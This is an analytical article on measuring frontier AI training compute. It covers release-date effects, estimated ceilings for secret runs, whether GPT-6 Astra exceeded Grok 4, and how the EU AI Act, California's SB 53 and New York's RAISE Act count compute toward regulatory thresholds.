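Epoch AI acknowledges that its projections of how many large models will exist use only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. It also warned in May 2026, in a note in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that data on closed frontier models were limited after early 2025. Grok 4 topped the list from July 2025 to September 2026, entirely within that period. The record would show the same pause if growth had stopped or if companies had stopped revealing their largest runs.

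### Dating by training or by release

Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release. These dates can be months apart, and all of them usually come after the main training run. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". The public rollout of GPT-6 Astra began in September. If training compute grows 5x a year, moving a model's date by one month changes its expected compute by about 14%.

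The gap between training and release is often longer. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5's main run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, and OpenAI released the model in late February 2025. If compute grows 5x a year, five months of growth is worth

5^(5/12) ≈ 2.0

so a model that is exactly on the trend at release would be twice the trend value when its training ended. With growth of 4x a year, the factor is 1.8. Dating GPT-4.5 from the start of training would move it back almost ten months and raise the factor to about 3.8 on the 5x trend.

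The choice of date can also change which model held the record. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 never held it by release date, because xAI released the larger Grok 3 ten days earlier. If runs are dated by the end of training instead, GPT-4.5 would have passed Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) to become the largest known run in September 2024, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, provided that xAI finished training Grok 3 after that.

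Moving every model's date back by the same five months doesn't change the growth rate. The rate changes only if the delay between the end of training and release differs between models. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose 24-fold in the 28 months between releases, or 3.9x a year. If Grok 4's delay was three months shorter than GPT-4's, the two runs ended 31 months apart and compute grew 3.4x a year. If it was three months longer, they ended 25 months apart and compute grew 4.6x a year.

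Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, once gave a rough timetable of nine months from receiving chips to releasing a model: three to set up the cluster, three for pre-training, and three for post-training and evaluation. A company that spends longer on safety testing, or that rejects a model and trains a replacement, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, will release its models later. A trend based on release dates could then slow for a year or so even if training runs kept growing at the same rate.

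### How much research compute goes to final runs

A company's spending gives some idea of how much unseen training it could have done. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
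|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, since a company pays for training before it releases the result. They converted each model's compute into chip-hours and priced those at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unknown compute.

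MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is estimated at $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps any research spending on Hailuo in the total.

OpenAI's total is uncertain because it comes from press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. The share spent on final runs would be about 12% if the $1 billion was the whole cost for 2024, or about 8% if the company spread the cost over three years.

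These are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If other research achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a company that spent 10% of its budget on final runs would use about 18% of its FLOP on them.

The remaining money pays for experiments, synthetic data and basic research, as well as any finished model that the company decides not to release. It is more than enough to cover a large hidden run. GPT-4.5's run cost about $400 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, duration and price. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion could have paid for about eleven more runs of that size.

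Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. More data may come from stock-market listings. In mid-November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's debut was days away and that OpenAI had postponed its own until 2027. A prospectus may give a total for research compute, but MiniMax's and Z.ai's did not break that total down by training run.

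### How large could a secret run be?

Chip counts give a firmer limit than spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five US developers had in use at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent matches the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s.

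OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025. Suppose it had put that entire half into one secret run for 90 days, starting in January 2026, and achieved 40% of the 8-bit peak:

(1.743 × 10⁶ × 0.5) × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × (7.78 × 10⁶) × 0.40 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is almost eleven times the estimate for Grok 4. The assumed utilisation is deliberately high, since DeepSeek-V3's training reached only about 17% of its chips' peak 8-bit performance. The table repeats the calculation for the other developers and gives the range implied by Epoch AI's 90% interval for their chips.

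| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Ceiling for a 90-day run (FLOP) | Range from chip estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 to 6.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 to 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 to 5.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 to 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

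A longer run or a larger share of the chips would raise these ceilings. OpenAI's ceiling would double if it had stopped serving customers and used every chip for the run. The table assumes that every company splits its compute evenly between research and customers, but only OpenAI's split comes from reported figures. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, so its ceiling may be too low. SpaceXAI has since agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

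The chip estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that their intervals involve some guesswork. For OpenAI, the estimate based on the company's own figures for electrical power, 1.74 million H100-equivalents, is close to the 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the same two methods differ more, giving 384,000 and 506,000. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo from OpenAI, which is a competitor and so not a neutral source.

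The ceilings also assume that chips in different places can work on one run without losing much efficiency. OpenAI rents its chips from several cloud companies, so it is unlikely to have half its fleet in one place. Anthropic has a much larger share of its chips at one site, Project Rainier, which Amazon built for it in Indiana. The campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would give 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so restricting the run to one site lowers Anthropic's ceiling by only about a fifth.

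Using so many chips for one model leaves fewer for everything else, which is how Josh You explained why OpenAI hadn't trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model by 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of that year and would have needed at least 200,000 for such a run, probably more. The run would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needed those chips for experiments and for customers, who by one estimate took 44% of its compute.

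You's minimum is rather optimistic. 200,000 H100s would have to run at 65% of their 16-bit peak, or 33% of their 8-bit peak, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run would need 325,000 chips, or 65% of the fleet that You assumed. So You's argument was, if anything, understated, at least for early 2025.

That argument weakened quickly as OpenAI's fleet grew. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s were equal to about 11% of the company's chips, and committing that share for three months is not obviously irresponsible. You's forecast was nevertheless that there would be no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The forum estimate for Claude Mythos implies that one had already happened by early 2026, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because it is only an estimate of what was possible.

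A secret run could beat the known record, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with less than 10²⁷ FLOP. Doing so in 90 days would take about 81,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of the 8-bit peak, or 162,000 at 20%. That is 5% to 9% of the chips OpenAI is estimated to have had at the end of 2025. The uncertainty in that estimate is larger than this share, so outsiders couldn't detect such a run from chip counts alone.

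OpenAI's past behaviour suggests a figure much smaller than the ceiling. If its fleet grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If half of that went to research and training, a tenth of that half went to final runs, as in 2024, and those runs achieved 20% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, all of OpenAI's final runs for the year would total about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only slightly more than Grok 4's training alone used, and about a tenth of the 90-day ceiling.

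The ceiling will have risen since then. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity. If OpenAI's capacity grew that much, the same calculation for the first three months of 2027 would give about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Which unreleased models belong on the list?

A list meant to show what developers can do should include their internal models. Companies use new models before releasing them to customers, and may use them to speed up their own research. In its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls the model its "first externally released model" to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier.

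But outsiders can't check most claims about internal models, and companies disclose them unevenly. OpenAI announced its mathematics model when it had remarkable results to show. Most of what outsiders know about Claude 3.5 Opus comes from one press report that Anthropic hasn't confirmed. If every reported model counted, a company that talked about its research would rank above an equally large competitor that kept quiet, and a few months of rumours could be mistaken for growth in compute.

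The list should include a finished model, released or not, if its developer has confirmed that it exists and someone has published a compute estimate with the reasoning behind it. Leaving out all unreleased models would distort comparisons, because companies differ in how much they release. If a developer held back its largest models, its training runs would seem to have stopped growing. The list should also give each model's release status, so that readers can calculate the record with or without unreleased models.

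At present the rule would add very little. OpenAI has confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model, but neither has a compute estimate. Claude 3.5 Opus has neither confirmation nor an estimate. Claude Mythos Preview formally qualifies, but its estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP depends on assumptions about the chips and training time. It therefore deserves at most Epoch AI's Speculative label, with an interval from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Replacing Grok 4's figure with this one would make the record much less reliable, although Grok 4's estimate is also weak.

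Abandoned and experimental runs fit better in a company's total research compute than in a list of models. A company can stop a run because its method failed, so the compute it used may be weak evidence of what the company can build. A very large abandoned run would still be good evidence of how many chips the company can use at once, and a list of training runs, rather than models, should include it if the company disclosed the figures.

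## What do laws count as training compute?

Laws that apply to AI models above a threshold of training compute also need a rule for what counts toward it. Depending on that rule, a developer near the threshold may or may not have to report a model or test it for dangers. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a long list of what belongs in the total. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its one-sentence rule includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

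New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a clause on distillation. The governor signed it that December in return for amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The June version therefore shows how a law can treat distillation, but it is not a reliable guide to what New York now requires.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, also used 10²⁶ as an interim reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether the order's threshold included fine-tuning.

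| | EU AI Act, with guidelines | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, and over $100 million of compute | 10²⁶ |
| RL | Yes, though not by name | Yes, by name | Not specified | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
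| Training the teacher | No | Not specified | Not added, but the law covers a frontier model's student if it cost over $5 million | Not specified |
| Reused base model | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Unreleased models | Some internal uses count as release | Developer covered once training starts | Main duties apply before deployment | Reporting during development |

"Not specified" means that none of these American texts explicitly requires a developer to count the compute that generated a model's training data. A court could still decide that the model was "trained using" that compute.

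### What goes into the European total

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to the act's introductory text.

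The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

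The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) doesn't list a change to the compute threshold among the key changes.

The developer counts the forward passes that generated synthetic data, including data it later threw away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

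The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning, but the same principles cover most of it. Updating the model counts because it changes the parameters directly. Generating rollouts counts because it is a form of data generation, and this includes rollouts that are later discarded. Scoring the rollouts should also count under the general rule. Training a separate reward model doesn't count, because the guidelines exclude it by name.

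The total also excludes purely diagnostic work, such as safety testing, and research that helps only through what people learn from it. A failed experiment in generating data therefore doesn't count if the developer discards the results. It could be hard to distinguish a failed experiment from the rejected part of a successful dataset, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to classify rejected data as a failed experiment.

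The Commission also uses a narrower count for a lower threshold. A model that generates text, speech, images or video will usually qualify as "general-purpose" above 10²³ FLOP, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. For models without systemic risk, training compute includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes generating synthetic data. The same model can therefore have two official totals, depending on which threshold its developer is checking.

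The guidelines' rules for counting operations match Epoch AI's practice. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, and calculations repeated to save memory don't count. Developers may estimate compute from chip-hours or by counting operations. For large models without separate experts, they may count operations with the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

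One technical footnote in the guidelines seems to be wrong. It lets developers ignore the extra compute for attention if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test even with texts billions of tokens long, so the test excludes almost nothing. The paper that the guidelines cite for the formula instead compares text length with the model's width, which is usually a few thousand, so its test is a real restriction.

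Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. This is much tighter than Epoch AI's best label, which allows a factor of three either way, but it still leaves a grey area. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be within the permitted error.

### Does a student inherit its teacher's compute?

The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, but not the compute used to run it. If the parent model generates private training text, the developer must count the compute used to generate it. The guidelines are less explicit about a parent model that only supplies probabilities for existing text, but the general rule suggests that the compute used to run it counts there too.

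Running the teacher can add enough compute to put a model over a legal threshold. For Llama 4, Maverick's own training and any separate runs of its teacher, Behemoth, are estimated to total between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That range is below the European threshold, but its top is below by less than the permitted error. Scout's total could be anywhere from 4.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on how Meta used Behemoth to train it, which the company didn't explain.

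The law firm DLA Piper reads the rule differently. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) states that distilled and quantised versions of a model must include the compute used for the original. That is right for quantised models, because they are copies of the original stored in fewer bits, and the guidelines require developers to count the training behind any parameters they reuse. But the firm's reading contradicts the exclusion for parent models when a distilled model starts with random parameters.

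But a student model might have the same legal status as its teacher even if the teacher's FLOP don't count towards its own. The Commission treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's "lifecycle", and it names distillation among the techniques that make separate models hard to tell apart. If a company distils its own large model into a small one, the Commission could argue that both are one model and that the large one's duties already apply. The guidelines don't settle when the two would count as one model.

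According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it. A strong student model may therefore still fall under the rules even if its total training compute is low.

### Old bases and unreleased models

Under the guidelines' lifecycle rule, if xAI built Grok 4 by further training Grok 3's base, the two count as one model, whose total compute rose as xAI added RL. Epoch AI's database lists them separately. A comparison in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission changed its position from its consultation draft, which allowed a developer's own modifications, including fine-tuning, to create a new model.

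A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

Grok 4 shows that the result of this test could depend heavily on the estimate of RL compute. Suppose a different company had done Grok 4's RL on Grok 3's base model, which took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the RL took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the difference between Epoch AI's entries for the two models, it would be 43% of the original compute and over the limit. If it took 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low estimate based on chip time and prices, it would be 20% and under the limit.

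SB 53 adds the base model's compute to the compute used for later modifications, without a one-third test. A small company's fine-tuned copy of a very large open model could therefore be a "frontier model". The company would probably not be a frontier developer, because the law applies that label to those who used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute themselves.

Duties under EU law can begin long before a model's release. Developers should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. In principle, a company that meant to offer the model in the EU would therefore have to report such a run even if it later abandoned the model.

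Unreleased models are harder to classify. The AI Act exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the guidelines, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only produces mathematical proofs for its developer is probably exempt. An unreleased teacher model is less clear-cut. The released student couldn't exist in the same form without it, but training another model looks more like development than like providing a service.

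Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using such models internally.

### One student under two laws

A hypothetical example shows how far the totals can differ. A company pre-trains a student model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The company's teacher model has 500 billion active parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 4 trillion tokens for the student, and the company keeps 1 trillion of them. In RL, the student generates 2 trillion tokens, and the company uses half of them in updates. A judge model the same size as the student processes every rollout once.

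| Use of compute | FLOP | In the EU total? | In the Californian total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Not specified, so left out here |
| RL, generation and updates | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring the rollouts | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, under the general rule | Yes, as part of RL |
| Training the judge | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | No | Not specified, so left out here |
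| Training the teacher | 120 × 10²⁴ | No | Not specified, so left out here |
| **Total** | | **1.07 × 10²⁵** | **6.7 × 10²⁴** |

The student is just over the European threshold and far below the Californian one. It exceeds the European threshold only because discarded text counts. Counting only the trillion tokens that the company kept would lower the total to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Publishing the synthetic data could lower it to 6.7 × 10²⁴, the same as the Californian total. Oddly, this exception means that releasing a dataset can lead the law to treat the model trained on it as less risky.

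The teacher's training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so the company is a frontier developer under California law whatever the student's total is. The June 2025 version of New York's act would have covered the student as well, because its training would cost more than the act's $5 million minimum for a student of a frontier model. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the student's own training would cost about $7 million to $14 million.

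### Can a developer trace its synthetic data?

A developer might object that it can't work out how much compute went into the synthetic data in its final training mixture. One model may write text for several projects, and filtering, rewriting and deduplication then remove much of it. Another team may reuse what is left months later, when nobody may know how much compute produced a particular document.

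The rule on discarded data partly answers this objection. Because everything generated for the dataset counts, the developer doesn't have to work out which documents were kept. It can get the compute from the generating model's logs, or calculate it as 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated. The guidelines also allow approximations where precise information is missing, as long as the developer documents its assumptions.

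The 30% margin helps too, because it applies to the total. In the example, 30% of the total is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the other figures were exact, the company could misjudge the compute for synthetic text by 80% and still meet the standard.

The guidelines have no rule for dividing the compute when several models train on the same text. The simplest reading is to count all of it toward each model, since each benefited from all the text. A company with poor records from before the rules applied may be able to report little more than a guess.

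### Three ways around a threshold

Before the Commission issued its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways a company could build a more capable model while staying under a threshold. One was fine-tuning, where the company would take a model just below the threshold and keep training it, hoping the extra compute didn't count. They thought it probably did count in the EU. For the American order, they proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, so that regulators wouldn't have to track many thousands of minor modifications.

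The 15% figure comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos took the random variation in that error to be about 1%, so they needed an improvement of about 2% to be confident that it was real. If the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, a 2% improvement takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

more compute, which they rounded up.

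This calculation assumes that a FLOP of fine-tuning adds about as much capability as a FLOP of pre-training, which isn't true of RL for reasoning. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, so a 15% minimum would have excluded the training behind one of the largest recent jumps in capability. The proposal would also treat a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 14% more of fine-tuning as below the threshold, even though its total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 avoids both problems by counting all RL and fine-tuning.

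Model reuse, which includes distillation, worried them more. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student trained with less compute than the threshold. They suggested either covering every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for students, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. Both proposals would cover Maverick. Only the first would cover Microsoft's phi-4, which took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train but whose teacher, GPT-4o, exceeds the threshold according to Epoch AI's estimate.

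The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak. It rests partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which isn't the same as how much compute they save at equal performance. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. In another, a student took 50 times less compute. The teacher rule doesn't require an estimate of these savings, but it would also cover tiny students with few of their teacher's abilities unless it had a minimum size or cost, like the $5 million in New York's June 2025 text.

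The Commission chose neither proposal and instead counts the teacher's forward passes but not its training. Heavy use of a hidden teacher therefore shows up in the student's total. A company can still keep that total down by using a small amount of very good text, or by training teacher and student together, as Meta did with Maverick.

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, and published experiments found compute savings of 20% to 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU for expanded models, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. The guidelines, published since then, don't adjust for these savings, but they do require developers to count the compute used to train reused parameters, so a company can't stay under a threshold by splitting one large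 run into two.

That seems right, because lowering a threshold to reflect savings is another way of weighting compute by its effect, and such weights soon go out of date. It would also be unfair to penalise expansion while ignoring mixture-of-experts designs and better data, which can save as much compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also proposed counting the extra compute a model uses when answering, which would make its legal status depend on how customers use it. Testing capabilities directly is a better response to all of these methods, and the Commission's power to designate models allows for it.

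### Why a law may count more than a statistic

A regulator can reasonably count compute more broadly than a statistician, because counting errors have different consequences for each. If a legal threshold misses a dangerous model, the law may not require anyone to test it. If the threshold covers a harmless one, the developer has some paperwork and can contest the classification, though in the EU the developer has to supply the evidence and can't rely on safety measures alone.

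Counting the same compute more than once also does little harm in a law. If five student models train on one set of synthetic text, the Commission can include the compute used to generate that text in all five totals, because it compares each total with a fixed threshold and never adds them up. The same rule would distort a database that tracks growth.

Laws also have to anticipate evasion. If generating data didn't count, a developer near the threshold could move work from training into data generation. Epoch AI's database doesn't have this problem, because nobody rearranges a training run to lower its entry there. Regulators can also ask for records of discarded text and failed runs, whereas statisticians can get those figures for only a few open models and almost none of the largest.

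The legal definitions hardly matter for classifying the largest models, because Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one even under Epoch AI's narrower count. The reports that the laws require could matter much more, because notifications to the European Commission must state a model's compute to two significant figures and describe how it was estimated. The Commission should therefore have better figures than any outsider for large models released in the EU since August 2025, but it has to protect confidential business information and trade secrets.

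## Which run was the largest known at the end of 2026?

GPT-6 Astra probably took more compute to train than Grok 4, but nobody seems to have published a FLOP figure for Astra. Epoch AI's November 2026 table still listed Grok 4 first, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The "largest known run" could mean the run with the largest published estimate, which is Grok 4, or the run most likely to be the largest given what developers have disclosed.

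Epoch AI also named Grok 4 in its September summary, but it may have written that before Astra came out. Parts of the summary may have been out of date, since it listed the largest known data centre's capacity as about 700,000 H100 chips, while Epoch AI's dashboard listed 1.5 million in early November. The summary is therefore weak evidence that Epoch AI had compared the two runs.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

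At a press briefing on 3 September, OpenAI called Astra its largest-ever training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had pre-trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the unit as "DBUs", which is almost certainly a transcription error, since 吕 reported GPUs from the same briefing.

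Greg Brockman gave the same number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but wouldn't discuss the model's size or architecture. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment work but doesn't give the compute used for each.

OpenAI's claim that Astra was its largest run sets a lower bound on Astra's compute, provided that the company ranks its runs by FLOP and not by number of chips. Its largest earlier run with an estimate is GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 4.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI had predicted that the next flagship would exceed it. But even the top of GPT-4.5's range is below Grok 4's estimate, so Astra could be OpenAI's largest run and still be smaller than Grok 4.

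### GPUs, not racks

Some press coverage confused GPUs with the racks that hold them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had trained on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) refers to GPUs in its headline but adds "server racks" after Huang's phrase in the article. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so a calculation based on 100,000 racks will overestimate the compute 72-fold.

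A run on 100,000 racks would have used 7.2 million GPUs, far more than OpenAI could have had. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 51,000 of these racks, with about 3.7 million GPUs, would use 10 gigawatts and roughly match all the AI chips in use at the time. At that rate, 100,000 racks would have needed about 20 gigawatts.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills only about 1,400 racks. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) assumes that each rack draws 140 kilowatts and that cooling and other equipment add 50%, which puts Astra's cluster at about 0.3 gigawatts. That is plausible for OpenAI, which had about 2 gigawatts of total capacity at the end of 2025, according to Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the LessWrong forum.

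### From chips to FLOP

Nvidia's GB200 GPUs have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. If Astra's pre-training used exactly 100,000 of them, the peak speed of the cluster in 16-bit arithmetic was

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

The total then depends on the training time, the number format and the utilisation.

| Training time | Number format | Utilisation | Total (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4 |
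|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 16-bit | 20% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5x |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 20% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.8x |
| 90 days | 16-bit | 35% | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4x |
| 90 days | 8-bit | 20% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6x |
| 120 days | 16-bit | 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.8x |
| 180 days | 8-bit | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.2x |

The highest total is twelve times the lowest. Training time accounts for a factor of three, and utilisation and number format for a factor of two each. The highest total is rather unlikely, because DeepSeek-V3 reached only about 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak, and OpenAI would have had to more than double that share for half a year.

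Infobae reports that training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source. It also reports a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it depends on the duration and isn't separate evidence for it.

The other evidence on duration is indirect but suggests roughly the same length. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Josh You's rough timetable allows three months for pre-training and three more for post-training and evaluation, which would put the start of Astra's training in early March. According to the tracking page *GPT 6*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on 12 March that the company was "training right now" at the Texas site and that he hoped the model would be the world's best. Altman didn't name the model, so it could have been an earlier one, such as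 GPT-5.6 Sol.

A comparison with GPT-4 also provides a rough check on the total. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with an eighth of a GB200's 16-bit speed. Astra had at least four times as many chips, so a run of the same length at the same utilisation would have used at least 32 times as much compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Astra's total at 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate would carry over to this figure.

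"More than 100,000" is a minimum, so the true totals should be somewhat higher than those in the table. Huang's "~100K+" suggests the number wasn't far above 100,000, and OpenAI would probably have announced 150,000 if it had used that many. An extra 30,000 GPUs would raise the total by 30%, about as much as extending the run from 90 days to 120.

Astra may have reached 10²⁷ FLOP in pre-training. On 100,000 GPUs, that would take 90 days at 51% of peak 16-bit throughput or 26% of peak 8-bit throughput. You's forecast that no new pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027 could therefore already be wrong without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

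### Was it larger than Grok 4?

At full 16-bit speed, 100,000 GB200s would take 23 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Astra's pre-training would therefore have matched Grok 4 if it ran for 90 days at 26% utilisation, or for 60 days at 39%. Both utilisation rates are ordinary for a large run, although the Beam team achieved only 18–21% on new Nvidia chips.

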